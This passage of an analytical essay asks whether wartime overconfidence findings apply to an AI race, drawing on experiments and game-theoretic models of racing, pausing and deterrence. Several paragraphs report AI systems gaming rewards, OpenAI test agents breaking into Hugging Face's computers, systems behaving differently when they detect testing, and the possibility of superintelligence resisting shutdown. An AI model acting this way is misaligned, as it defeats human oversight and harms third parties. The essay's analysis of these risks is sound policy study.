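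Each new AI model lets people check their estimates of who is ahead, so their judgements about who will reach advanced AI first could improve with practice. But nobody has had practice judging whether a lead in advanced AI would be decisive, or whether the leader could keep the system under control.

### Confidence and attack in a wargame

Dominic Johnson and his colleagues looked for a direct link between confidence and aggression in *Overconfidence in Wargames* (2006). About 200 volunteers played in pairs, each as the leader of an imaginary country in dispute with a neighbour over newly discovered diamonds. They decided how much to spend on their armed forces, and could bargain or go to war. Winners earned a small cash bonus. Before the game, players predicted how they would rank among all the participants.

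On average, the players expected to finish well above the middle. This is better evidence of bias than the business owners' rating their firms above similar ones, because the average rank in a group is always the middle one. Players who ranked themselves higher were more likely to launch unprovoked attacks, and those who expected to do best tended to do worst. Men were more overconfident than women and attacked more often. Testosterone levels were related to players' expectations across the whole group but not among men or women separately, so the hormone may have had no effect of its own.

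The experiment doesn't prove that confidence caused the attacks. The researchers measured the players' confidence but did not change it, and some players may have expected to do well because they already meant to attack. A better test would raise or lower the confidence of randomly chosen players and count the attacks that followed. The players also had no advisers, voters or allies to restrain them, and nobody died if they lost.

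Overconfidence can be an advantage in other settings. In *Fortune Favours the Bold*, Johnson, Weidmann and Cederman (2011) built a computer simulation in which many states fought each other. Some overestimated their strength, some judged it correctly and others underestimated it. The overconfident states came to dominate because they attempted more conquests, which brought them more resources, and were more likely to gang up on weak neighbours. The accurate states passed up wars they would probably have won. The simulation shows that this can happen under certain rules, but not how often it has happened in history.

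The two results are compatible. Overconfidence may hurt most people who have it and still be common among the winners of a contest, because a few of those who take big risks win a great deal. Anyone who studied only the winners might mistake their boldness for good judgement.

### Presidents and chief executives

Voters and investors may have chosen heads of government and company chiefs partly for their confidence. According to The New Yorker, the psychologist Philip Tetlock found in his research on political forecasting that the press gave more coverage to pundits whose interviews were more interesting, but that how interesting they were was only weakly related to their accuracy. If voters and boards reward people in the same way, the average leader will be more overconfident than the average official. This is plausible but hard to test on heads of government, because there are so few of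 them.

There is better evidence for business. The economists Itzhak Ben-David, John Graham and Campbell Harvey collected more than 13,300 forecasts of the American stock market over ten years, mainly from chief financial officers. In *Managerial Miscalibration* (2013), they report that the executives gave ranges they were 80 percent sure would contain the market's return, but the return fell inside them only 36 percent of the time. The market is very hard to predict, but the executives could have given wider ranges. Those who gave ranges too narrow for the market also tended to do so for their own firms, and their firms invested and borrowed more. Finance chiefs are probably more cautious than the founders of AI companies, though the researchers didn't test that.

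Leaders do have some advantages over Friedman's officials, such as staff, secret information and time to think about the biggest decisions. They also decide in groups, but it's unclear whether this helps. Friedman cites research showing that groups with varied views can correct individual errors, while groups that already agree can become more extreme. A cabinet or board that a confident leader has picked is more likely to be like-minded.

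### Stated and held confidence

Surveys can't settle how much to discount a public claim, because public claims include deliberate exaggeration as well as honest error. Suppose a company chief tells investors there is a 90 percent chance of winning an AI race safely. Privately he thinks the chance is 70 percent, and the true chance is 50 percent. Investors who believe him are wrong by 40 percentage points, but he is overconfident by only 20. The other 20 are exaggeration, which teaching him about calibration won't remove because he already believes the lower figure.

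Friedman's officials had little reason to exaggerate, because they answered anonymously and in return got private feedback on their own biases. Their errors are therefore evidence that people can be far too sure even when they have nobody to impress. A discount based on the survey would be too small for a public promise by someone who shares the officials' bias and is also trying to raise money or frighten a rival. Leaders sometimes publicly understate their confidence, too. A president who privately expects a war to last a month may announce three so that he can claim credit for finishing early.

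Whether a leader's public or private estimate matters more depends on who is using it. Citizens judging a promise need to correct for the whole gap between the promise and the truth. Someone predicting whether a leader will start a war or join a race needs to know what he privately believes, because he will act on that. A rival government often can't tell the two estimates apart, and may speed up its own programme in response to a boast the speaker never believed.

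A bluff can also become a sincere belief. If Johnson is right that overconfidence evolved partly as a way to bluff, the bluff should work best when the bluffer believes it. A founder who has spent years telling investors and new employees that the company will win may end up believing it. A sceptical adviser would then have to correct a real belief, even though it began as a sales pitch.

Private records and consequential actions usually show how confident leaders are better than speeches do. Hitler's cuts in arms production in 1941, for example, showed that his confidence was real. Actions by AI companies are harder to interpret. A company that says the risk of losing control is small but spends heavily on preventing it may be hiding its fears, or it may think the risk is small because of that spending.

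## Where an AI race differs from a war

Surveys and experiments show that people are often overconfident, but they don't show whether leaders' mistakes about wars carry over to an AI race. That depends on how similar the two are. Some differences make errors more or less likely, which changes how much to lower our confidence in a claim that one side will win safely. Others change only how bad an error would be, which affects how good the odds must be for racing to be worthwhile, but not how much to trust the claim.

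### A laboratory problem has no will

Leaders have often been wrong about a war because they misjudged how hard others would fight. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, lists wars that scholars have explained this way. Germany in 1914 may have misjudged Russia's and Britain's readiness to fight, and Hitler later misjudged how long Britain and France would tolerate his eastward expansion. Japan's leaders in 1941 did not expect the United States to fight a long war for the South Pacific. In Korea, the North misjudged American willingness to defend the South, and the Americans then misjudged Chinese willingness to defend the North.

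A team trying to make an AI model more capable, or to keep one under control, may face a very hard problem, but it does not face an enemy who can call in allies or hold out until voters lose patience. A solution, once found, usually keeps working. The American forecasts of 2003 and 2026 fit this argument, since they were wrong about the enemy's submission and not about the opening campaign, the part most like engineering. On this view, generals' mistakes are no reason to doubt a company that expects to reach a technical goal.

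This is the strongest argument against the analogy, but it goes too far. Fearon's wars are only examples, and nobody has shown what share of wartime error comes from misjudging the enemy's will. Taking away the enemy removes only one source of error, since engineers make mistakes without one, as the Navy's did with the railgun.

An AI race also has opponents, so claims that a lead will be decisive, that it will last and that nobody will interfere are predictions about what other people will do. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) describe how a rival that has fallen behind could respond. It could steal the leader's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. The paper reported that AI companies were generally thought to be at level two or three on a five-level cybersecurity scale, whose top level would keep out the best-funded state hackers, and were unlikely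 to reach four or five within months. The rival could also become a customer and train its own model on the leader's answers, or it could sabotage or bomb a data centre. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that companies may learn to prevent theft, perhaps with the help of AI, so a lead might last longer than they expect.

Even the winner of an AI race would need other people to give in. Weisiger thinks an occupier with very capable AI might meet more resistance than past occupiers did, because nationalists would dismiss any message favouring the occupier as machine-made propaganda. He adds that nuclear powers have often struggled against countries without nuclear weapons, so a state that somehow gained a nuclear monopoly might still lose many ordinary disputes.

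Safety problems can surprise people too. Developers train AI systems by rewarding behaviour that stands in for what they want, and capable systems often find unintended ways to earn the reward. Rendall and colleagues report evidence that some systems knowingly break rules in the process. They cite investigations of a July 2026 incident in which agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Advanced systems can also often tell when they are being tested, and they sometimes behave differently as a result. Like a general facing a deceptive enemy, a team that relies on such tests may be misled by behaviour meant for the test. This can happen even if the system is not conscious and has no hostile aims.

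Developers still have an advantage over generals because they can examine the inside of a model and change it. The argument that a technical problem, unlike an enemy, has no will gives strong support to forecasts of who will build something first, but weak support to forecasts that rivals will submit. Nobody yet knows how well the argument applies to controlling the system itself.

### Knowing who is ahead

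Some mistakes in war become clear quickly. Russia's plan to take Kyiv had failed within about five weeks of the 2022 invasion, when its army had to retreat. An AI race has no comparable test, and the competitors do not agree on where it ends. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers, the combined estimate was a 50 percent chance that AI would outperform people at nearly all tasks by 2047. Rendall and colleagues note that many experts now expect this within a decade, and that a few think artificial general intelligence already exists.

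Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that a race needs a definite goal, which they take to be a decisive strategic advantage. But reaching a particular level of AI may not give a country that advantage. If levels had numbers, a country at level 16 might have no great advantage over a rival at level 15, while a country at level 30 might be able to dominate that rival. Nobody knows how big a lead the winner would need.

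Benchmarks, the standard tests of AI systems, are less conclusive than they seem. In a 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that the tasks easiest to score are the least like professional work. OpenAI's GPT-4 reportedly scored among the top 10 percent on the American bar exam, but that showed little about whether it could practise law. When a system masters a benchmark, researchers usually discover what the benchmark left out and write a harder one. Companies have since replaced GPT-4, but a high test score still does not guarantee useful work, so two rivals can choose different tests and each conclude that it is ahead.

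Companies that can watch their rivals' products should judge who is ahead better than generals do before a war, since battle tests the generals' beliefs only after the war has started. But feedback on what a lead will be worth is slow, which lets mistaken beliefs survive and is a reason to discount claims about it more heavily.

Governments can count an army's soldiers and guns and still misjudge its strength. In 1904, Japan's army thought it had an even chance of winning, while Russian leaders were almost certain that they would win, so the two sides' estimates added up to nearly 150 percent. Fearon attributes much of the gap to information that Japan had and Russia lacked. Japanese spies had studied the Russian forces in the region, and Japan's leaders knew how far a decade of reform had improved their own army.

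The Russians misjudged how well the Japanese army would fight, and quality that is hard to judge from outside matters even more in AI. Rendall and colleagues also point out that a state might enter a crisis without knowing that an enemy has already broken into its computers. Hidden capabilities probably make mutual optimism more likely between governments in an AI race than it was between armies. The effect should be smaller between companies that sell their models to the public.

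### No day on which it starts

Japan's fifty-fifty estimate is on record because an imperial council met on 4 February 1904 to decide on war, and someone had to state the odds. Governments and companies enter an AI race gradually, through budgets, chip orders and new models, and none of these steps requires anyone to state the odds of the whole undertaking. Some wars, such as the American war in Vietnam, also began gradually, so the difference is not absolute.

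It isn't clear that the United States and China are racing to build superintelligence. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum noted in 2025 that researchers still moved between leading laboratories and countries, and that companies still published the weights of many advanced models. In October 2026 Rendall and colleagues added that the United States had repeatedly loosened its controls on chip exports, which is odd for a country in an all-out race. They quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh's conclusion that the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". These judgements depend on public evidence, so they could miss a secret programme.

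If Johnson and Tierney's Rubicon theory is right and governments have not yet committed themselves to a race, their judgement may still be fairly balanced, and it would be a mistake to discount their confidence as heavily as that of wartime leaders. This does not apply to companies that have already committed themselves by spending billions on data centres. Governments could also become committed by accident. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that a country that starts racing because it thinks its rival will race may convince the rival that it has to race too.

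### The bargain before a war

To illustrate how a bargain could prevent a war, Fearon imagines two people dividing $100, who can each pay $20 to fight for the whole sum. At even odds, fighting is worth $30 to each, so any split that gives each more than $30 would suit both. If each is certain of winning, fighting seems worth $80 to both, and no split can give both that much.

Fear of losing control of AI can make room for a deal that mutual optimism would otherwise rule out. Suppose an AI race for a $100 prize costs each side $20 and carries a 20 percent chance that people lose control of AI, which each side counts as a $100 loss. With even odds, the race is worth 0.8 × 50 − 0.2 × 100 − 20, or $0, to each side, so any share of the prize is better than racing. Even if each side is certain it would come first, the race is worth only 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 100 − 20, or $40, so any split between 40–60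 and 60–40 would suit both. But if each side also believes it would keep control, the race again looks worth $80 to both, and no split would suit them. When both sides claim they can win safely, they are optimistic about both the contest and the danger.

A war can start without both sides being optimistic. *Reasoning about War with Uncertainty about Victory* (Fey and Ramsay 2019) studies a model in which either country can start a war by itself. In one example, a new weapon has just appeared, and each country can attack with it, defend against it, or do neither. Each country knows only its own ability. A country that can attack has a 90 percent chance of beating one that can do neither, but only a 30 percent chance against one that can defend. All other pairings are even. Peace gives each country half of the prize, and war does little damage.

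A country that can attack or defend wins 57 percent of the time on average, so war looks better to it than peace. Two countries that can only defend stay at peace even though both are optimistic, because each reasons that a rival that has not attacked probably lacks the weapon, and a defence is worth nothing against a weapon the rival does not have. A country that can attack goes to war every time, even against a country that knows it is weak. Fey and Ramsay found that in models of this kind mutual optimism is never necessary for war, and that one potentially optimistic side is enough to create some risk of it. An AI race has the same structure, since any one competitor can speed up without the others' consent. A discount that makes most leaders more cautious will not prevent a race if the most confident one ignores it.

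### What could replace the bargain

Governments that want to avoid an AI race would have to agree on how fast to go or on what nobody may build, and each would worry that others might cheat. Fearon illustrates a similar problem with two gunslingers. Both prefer peace to a duel, but each would most like to shoot the other in the back, so without a sheriff neither can trust the other.

Suppose a state that secretly breaks an AI agreement has an 80 percent chance of winning the $100, at a cost of $20. Each state would need at least $60 from the agreement to make it worth keeping, and $100 is not enough to give both that much. If inspectors could catch cheating early enough to lower the cheat's chance to 60 percent, $40 each would be enough. Sanctions that added $15 to the cheat's costs would also work, because each state would then need only $45. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum recommend both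 remedies, which they call verification and enforcement, but they say there are few concrete proposals for enforcement strong enough to stop a state that hopes to dominate the world.

States might rely on threats instead of an agreement. Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed in 2025 that rival states deter each other from building superintelligence by threatening to sabotage any project that comes close. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think this could gain time but would not last, because better chips and methods will eventually let states train powerful systems without huge data centres that an enemy can find. A state might also attack because it wrongly believed a rival was training such a system in secret.

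An AI race could also give a country a reason to attack before its rival develops powerful AI. Suppose the two dispute something worth $100, and war would cost the country $20. If it has a 70 percent chance of winning today, war is worth $50 to it. If its chance will fall to 10 percent once the rival has powerful AI, war will then be worth less than nothing, and the rival could take the whole $100 without a fight. The rival would promise it $60 to avoid an attack now, but nothing would make the rival keep that promise once it had powerful AI. Fearon stresses that the weakening state in such cases fears "the peace it will have to accept" rather than a later attack. This danger doesn't depend on overconfidence, so correcting for optimism would not remove it.

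Promises are also hard to believe when lying carries no penalty. On 21 July 1914 the Russian foreign minister warned the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia. German officials paid little attention because they expected Russia to bluff. Three days earlier their foreign secretary had predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg". A government that says it would slow its AI programme if others did has the same problem. Fearon's remedy is to make a sacrifice that a liar would avoid.

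Rendall and colleagues suggest that a state that learns how to keep advanced AI under control could give the method to its rivals without first negotiating an agreement, because no state gains when a rival loses control of its AI. During the Cold War the United States told the Soviet Union about permissive action links, devices that hinder the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Sharing safety methods would also signal that a state did not want a race. Some methods would probably also help a rival build better systems, which would make states more reluctant to share them.

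### A danger that falls on everyone

Rendall and colleagues see three dangers in an AI race: being overtaken, war and loss of control. The record of leaders' overconfidence before wars bears most directly on the danger of war. Rendall and colleagues expect a race to push governments towards letting machines make decisions about nuclear weapons. The Soviet Union set a precedent with its "dead hand" system for automating a launch. A race would also raise tensions over Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips.

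Losing control of AI differs from losing a war in whom it harms. Wars also harm neutral countries, and Fearon notes that leaders often enjoy the benefits of war while soldiers and citizens suffer the harm. But a country that starts a war can hope that its enemy will suffer most, while a loss of control over AI would harm the winner of the race along with everyone else. This should make governments careful, though Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang fear that officials might "tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control" if the alternative was to fall behind.

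The least careful competitor may also decide the outcome for everyone. Suppose that five developers each have a 10 percent chance of wrongly judging a dangerous system to be safe. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least one makes the mistake is 41 percent. The most reckless government can similarly start a war, but its neighbours can often stay out of it.

Some supporters of racing argue that a lead would make everyone safer. Aschenbrenner wrote in 2024 that a country well ahead could slow down at the critical moment and spend the time on safety. Rendall and colleagues answer that his plan depends on several doubtful assumptions. China would have to hold off attacking until the United States succeeded, then either accept American terms or have its regime toppled without more harm to the United States than it could bear. The American government would also have to care enough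 about safety to use its lead to improve it. People have made assumptions like each of these in war and been wrong, expecting the enemy to wait, submit or be defeated with few losses to their own side, or their own leaders to stop in time.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that speed reduces safety directly. If racing doubles the pace of progress, each generation of AI is available for safety research for half as long before a more powerful one replaces it. They also use a model by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith in which development is safe only while a developer's most capable system stays below the level the developer can handle. Tests can warn the developer before a system crosses that level, but the warning helps only if the developer can stop. A race makes stopping harder, so a developer that moves fast enough to come first may be less likely to stay in control.

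For most of an AI race, retreat is easier than in a war, because a company can halt a training run without being attacked. Near the end, retreat might become impossible. Countries can recover from lost wars, but people might never regain control from a system far more capable than they are. This is a reason to demand better odds before racing, but not to further discount estimates of those odds.

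The AI itself might become a third party to the contest. Rendall and colleagues warn that superintelligence might pursue aims that nobody gave it and resist attempts to switch it off. They describe a possible standoff where people and the AI each fear that the other will strike first. No army has had to fight a weapon with aims of its own, so past wars provide no base rate for this kind of conflict.

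The other evidence about AI risk is thin. Rendall and colleagues report that 40 percent of AI researchers in the 2023 survey put the chance of power-seeking AI emerging by 2043 at 50 percent or higher. They also quote the researcher Rose Hadshar, who judged that year that it was hard to be very confident either that power-seeking AI posed a large existential risk or that it posed none. Even setting aside leaders' overconfidence before wars, a leader who claims that control is assured is more certain than this evidence allows.

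### If AI spreads like electricity

Narayanan and Kapoor reject the idea that AI is a race to a decisive prize. They think AI is a normal technology, which can transform society as electricity did, but over decades. Factory owners gained little from electric motors until they had redesigned their buildings and retrained their workers, and the benefits took nearly 40 years after Edison's first power station to show up in productivity figures. In August 2024, about 40 percent of American adults had used generative AI, but they used it for only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of working hours. If AI spreads this slowly, a short lead would give no one much power.

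They see no straightforward reason for countries to compete by cutting safety, because most of the harm from a careless use of AI would fall on the country that allowed it. They compare AI to nuclear power, which never set off an arms race as nuclear weapons did. The market also sometimes rewards cautious companies. Waymo, which has a reputation for careful testing, leads in self-driving cars, while Uber sold its self-driving unit and Cruise lost its licence and fell behind.

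Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to keep control of AI through familiar engineering, such as audits, limits on what a system may access, and automatic shutdowns. They call deception by AI systems "a mere engineering problem", though an important one, and think a developer would notice a system behaving badly on small tasks before giving it important ones. If they are right, leaders' overconfidence before wars has little bearing on AI, since there is no decisive victory to overrate. The claim that an AI race can be won safely would still be wrong, but for a different reason, which is that it exaggerates both the prize and the danger.

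One weakness of Narayanan and Kapoor's view for this question is that they leave out military AI, where a decisive advantage would matter most. They also expect harm to come mainly from using AI rather than developing it, but OpenAI's agents harmed another company, Hugging Face, by attacking it during testing. It is still unclear whether they are right that AI will not be much better than trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. In June 2026 Hackenburg and colleagues reported in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* that AI was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising donations. Narayanan and Kapoor had already objected to tests of this kind, because people often give to charity willingly.

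### Which way each difference points

The table shows which way each difference should move a discount based on wars. Where the entry is "none", the difference may still be a reason for caution, but that reason does not come from the war record.

| Feature | In a war | In an AI race | Effect on the discount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opponent | An army that fights back | Rivals who mostly build, but can steal or attack | Smaller for who gets there first; little change for whether rivals submit |
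| Test of the plan | Battle, often within weeks | Disputed benchmarks and no agreed finish line | Smaller for who is ahead; larger for what a lead is worth |
| Start | Usually a decision on a known date | Gradual escalation | Unclear; perhaps smaller for governments that have not committed themselves |
| Who bears the cost | Mainly the two sides | Everyone, if people lose control | None, but one careless competitor can harm all |
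| Way out | Retreat or settlement | Easy at first, perhaps impossible later | None, but racing needs better odds |
| Measuring strength | Soldiers and guns that others can count | Capabilities that others cannot see | Larger between governments, less so between companies |
| The weapon | Has no aims of its own | Might act against both sides | None; the risk needs its own evidence |

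## Models and simulations of AI races

The differences between a war and an AI race affect how far to trust leaders' confidence, but a race may be reckless even without overconfident leaders. Economists and philosophers have built models in which every player knows the odds and still takes risks that leave everyone worse off. These models show that recklessness alone doesn't prove bad judgement, though they can't show that real leaders judge the odds correctly.

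### Trading safety for speed

In *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modeled several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. A random draw sets each team's ability, and each team then picks a safety level between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its ability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI is safe. If the winner chose 0.7, there is a 30 percent chance of a disaster that ruins every team.

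A team values its own safe win at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's safe win at 1 − *e*, where *e* measures the hostility between the teams. If *e* is 1, the team considers a rival's safe win as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that abilities can fall anywhere between 0 and 1 and that no team knows any team's ability, including its own. If all *n* teams choose the same safety level *s*, each has a 1/*n* chance of winning. A team that cuts its safety level by a small amount *x* raises its chance of winning by about *x*, and winning is worth *e* × *s* more to it than losing, where *e* measures the hostility between teams. The cut also makes its AI less safe by *x*, but that matters only if it wins, so the expected loss is *x*/*n*. The gain and the loss balance when *s* = 1/(*n* × *e*). Two completely hostile teams therefore choose 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50 percent. Five such teams choose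 0.2, and the chance rises to 80 percent, because a team that is less likely to win expects to lose less by cutting safety.

More information can also raise the risk. Suppose the two hostile teams each learn their own ability and their rival's. The weaker team would accept any risk of disaster rather than lose, so the stronger team can't set its safety level higher than the size of its lead. Otherwise the weaker team could win by dropping its own precautions. The gap between two random abilities averages one third, so the chance of disaster averages 67 percent, compared with 50 percent when neither team knew either ability.

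Adding a third team to an AI race can slightly lower the risk if each team knows only its own ability and cares little about who wins. The best of three teams tends to be more able than the best of two, so it can put more into safety.

No team in this model is overconfident, but overconfidence could make disaster more likely. If the stronger team has a lead of 0.6 and knows it, it chooses a safety level of 0.6, and the chance of disaster is 40 percent. If it thinks its lead is 0.8, it chooses 0.8, and a better-informed rival can win with a safety level just below 0.2. The leader's mistake makes it more careful, but the chance of disaster doubles to about 80 percent because the less careful rival wins.

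### A catastrophe that everyone shares

People often assume that a large enough catastrophe would frighten competitors into slowing down. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that it may not if the catastrophe would hit both sides equally. In his model, two states are close to deploying artificial general intelligence. The first to deploy pays a cost *I*. With probability *π* its system is safe and it wins a prize *V*, and otherwise a catastrophe costs each state *D*. Tan assumes that the loser gets almost none of the prize, so the two options are worth:

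- deploying first: *πV* − (1 − *π*)*D* − *I*
- letting the rival deploy first: −(1 − *π*)*D*

The catastrophe term appears in both lines, so it cancels when a state compares them, leaving only *πV* − *I*. If the prize is worth 50, deployment costs 10 and the system is 80 percent likely to be safe, the advantage of going first is 30, however bad the catastrophe would be.

| Cost of a catastrophe to each state | Value of deploying first | Value of letting the rival go first | Advantage of going first |
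|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 | 0 | 30 |
| 300 | −30 | −60 | 30 |
| 600 | −90 | −120 | 30 |

In the last two rows, a state deploys even though it expects to lose by doing so. Tan calls the range of prizes where this happens the "suicide region". It covers prizes from 12.5 to 87.5 when the loss from a catastrophe is 300, and extends to 162.5 when the loss is 600. A worse catastrophe therefore makes it more likely that states will race at an expected loss.

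The result depends on what a state expects to happen if it waits. Tan supposes that the rival will deploy immediately, with the same chance of catastrophe. If the rival would wait too, waiting would be worth 0, which is better than −30. Tan also assumes that AI gets safer with more research time, so a rival that deployed a year later would be less dangerous and the two catastrophe terms would no longer cancel. He replies that his model describes a race already under way, in which a state can't expect its rival to stop. He contrasts this with a nuclear standoff, where a state that doesn't strike can expect to survive, so it has more reason to wait the more destructive a war would be.

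Overconfidence about safety makes the race worse. Suppose both states' systems are 80 percent likely to be safe, but each state thinks its own is 90 percent likely to be safe. Each then believes that going first would also protect the world from its rival's less safe system, which Tan calls the saviour's trap. If a catastrophe would mean a loss of 300, the perceived advantage of going first rises from 30 to 65, and each state would deploy even if the prize were worth nothing. Correcting the error lowers the advantage to 30, but both states still race because it remains above zero.

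### Races that trust could prevent

Other researchers think that states could hold back if each expected the other to do the same. People who favour an American race to superintelligence usually assume that it would give its first builder a decisive military advantage, and that states understand this and care most about their own survival. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that if both assumptions are true, the race is extremely dangerous. Rivals would have reason to attack the project before it succeeded. An advantage over every army and every other AI system would probably require very rapid progress, which would make the system harder to control. And whoever controlled it could overpower their own country's democratic institutions.

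Katzke and Futerman see only three ways to run a project to build superintelligence without a serious risk of war. The rival might not realise what superintelligence could do, the project might stay secret, or the rival might think its chance of winning was good enough that it need not attack. In the last case the rival's optimism prevents an attack, but only in a race so close that nobody can spare time for safety.

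They conclude that the contest is a trust dilemma, in which each side prefers to hold back if the other does. In their example, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. (Their printed table seems to reverse these last two numbers, but only this order fits their description.) With these payoffs, a state should hold back if it thinks the other is more than 11 percent likely to do so. Inspections could therefore prevent a race even if they were far from perfect.

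Confidence in a safe win can remove a state's incentive to cooperate. If a state believes that racing alone would give it a payoff of 12 instead of 2, it will race whatever the other does, and trust will not prevent this. Both states could make this mistake at once, since each can imagine getting ahead.

Katzke and Futerman also give an example in which a state races without making a mistake. The United States is about to build superintelligence and estimates a 10 percent chance of losing control of it. It also thinks there is a 20 percent chance that China will build superintelligence if the United States stops, which it considers as bad as losing control. A government that cares only about national survival will go ahead. If the true chance of losing control is 30 percent, a more accurate estimate would lead it to stop. If both estimates are right, it would stop only if a Chinese project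 became less likely, which is why Katzke and Futerman put much weight on verification.

### When a pause is in a state's interest

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models when it would be in two states' own interest to stop developing superintelligence. Each state either races, with a 15 percent risk of catastrophe, or pauses to make development as safe as possible, which slows it down. Its best choice depends on how far ahead one state is, how much the winner gains over the loser, how uncertain the technology is, and how bad losing control would be. These factors produce four possible situations.

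| Situation | What the states do | When it arises |
|---|---|---|
| Safe harmony | Both pause | Losing control looks far worse than losing the race |
| Preemption | Both race | Each fears the rival's victory more, especially when they are nearly level |
| Trust | Both pause or both race | Each wants to pause only if the other does |
| Subversion | The leader pauses and the other races | The leader fears catastrophe, but its rival sees a chance to overtake |

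A simplified case shows how leaders' beliefs about risk can determine whether states agree to pause. Suppose two states are level, the winner takes everything, and a state that races while the other pauses is sure to come first. Call the value of a safe win 1 and the harm from losing control *C*. If both pause, each has an even chance of winning, worth 0.5. If racing carries a 15 percent risk of losing control, racing alone is worth 0.85 − 0.15*C*, so a state should join a pause if *C* is above about 2.3. A state that puts the risk at 5 percent values racing alone at 0.95 − 0.05*C* and will join only if *C* is above 9. When *C* is between 2.3 and 9, overconfidence about safety therefore rules out a pause that states could agree to if they judged the risk correctly. When *C* is below 2.3, even states that judge the risk correctly will race.

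Roussel and colleagues find that states have more reason to pause when they are moderately unsure who would win a sprint, or whether superintelligence is possible. The security officials Friedman studied were far too sure of their answers, and in Roussel and colleagues' model that kind of overconfidence makes racing look better.

Roussel and colleagues think a pause is becoming more likely because people increasingly see losing control of AI as catastrophic. They point to open letters by researchers and to polls, including one in which 64 percent of Americans said superintelligence should wait until it is demonstrably safe. These letters and polls are weak evidence about the people who would decide on a pause. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all signed a 2023 statement on the risk of extinction from AI, and their companies went on building more capable systems. The paper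 is a preprint, and two of the seven people who wrote it work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence.

### When a rival can't see you stop

Firms in an AI race may be unable to stop even if they want to. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that each earn more as their own technology improves and less as their rival's does. Further development raises the chance of a disaster that permanently ends both firms' profits. Both firms know how large this risk is, and it goes away only if both stop.

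If each firm can see immediately when the other stops, the race goes no further than a certain point. Fudenberg and Koh calculate that point by imagining a single firm that keeps wrongly believing its rival is about to stop, and so overestimates the profit from continuing. In some cases, well-informed firms go exactly as far as this mistaken firm would, so an outsider who saw only how far they had gone could easily think they were overoptimistic.

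The danger grows when firms are slow to learn that a rival has stopped. In one example, if the model's unit of time is a year, disaster would arrive within about a year on average if the firms kept racing. Stopping together at once would be worth ten times a firm's current annual profit, while racing on would be worth only about 1.2 times. Yet if a firm would take more than 15 years on average to notice that its rival had stopped, it can be rational for both to race until disaster. It can also be rational for both to stop, but neither gains by stopping alone.

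Doubts about the rival have a similar effect. Fudenberg and Koh suppose that each firm might be a fanatic that will never stop. In the same example, if firms take two years on average to notice that the other has stopped, they always race to disaster when each thinks the other is less than about 9 percent likely to be rational. Between 9 and 17 percent, they may either stop together at once or race to disaster. Above 17 percent, two rational firms become less likely to race forever as that probability rises.

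Faster monitoring can make an agreement to stop harder to reach, because it tempts each firm to keep going until it has confirmed that the other has stopped. At about 8 percent trust, firms could agree to stop if news took less than 0.6 years or more than 2.3 years to arrive, but not if it took anywhere in between.

The belief that does the damage here is distrust of the rival. As in the missile gap, the players can race without overrating themselves.

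### An experiment with two companies

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) tested how people behave in a small race of this kind. They recruited 471 people online, of whom 340 finished. Each player ran a company competing with one other player's, and in each round chose Safe or Unsafe development. Safe moved the company forward one step, and Unsafe moved it one and a half. Unsafe also paid more immediately, whatever the rival did. After five rounds, each further round had a 20 percent chance of being the last.

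Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 units of play money, worth £2. But the winner risked a setback that would wipe out everything they had earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner chose Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent. The players knew the maximum and could see their current risk on the screen.

A player could understand all of this and still choose Unsafe. Over nine rounds with a maximum of 60 percent, two players who always chose Safe would tie and earn 59 units each. A player who chose Unsafe once against a rival who never did would win outright and earn about 103 units on average.

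| Maximum risk of a setback | Players analysed | Unsafe choices after the first round |
|---|---|---|
| 10 percent | 97 | 64 percent |
| 60 percent | 105 | 56 percent |
| 90 percent | 136 | 56 percent |

Neither of the researchers' two main preregistered predictions held up. Players took almost exactly as many risks at a maximum of 90 percent as at 60 percent. Their willingness to gamble, measured by which of six bets they chose, did not predict how they played either. In the 10 percent version, which the researchers added later, people chose Unsafe somewhat more often, but the difference was fairly small, at about a third of a standard deviation. The groups also differed in makeup. More than two thirds of the 10 percent group were South African, compared with under a quarter of the 60 percent group.

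The researchers then looked for other patterns in 2,888 decisions. The clearest was that players tended to copy their rivals, with the odds of choosing Unsafe roughly 2.4 times as high if the rival had just done so. This pattern was weaker in the type of analysis they had preregistered, where it narrowly missed statistical significance.

The evidence for the title's claim is weaker still. In one analysis, each step that a player fell behind raised the odds of choosing Unsafe by about a third, but only when both players had chosen Safe in the previous round. The probability of an effect at least that large arising by chance was 4.8 percent, just under the conventional limit of 5. When the analysis ignored players' first moves, the probability was 11.3 percent. After a player's own Unsafe choice, the pattern disappeared or reversed. The experiment is only weak evidence that falling behind makes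 people reckless.

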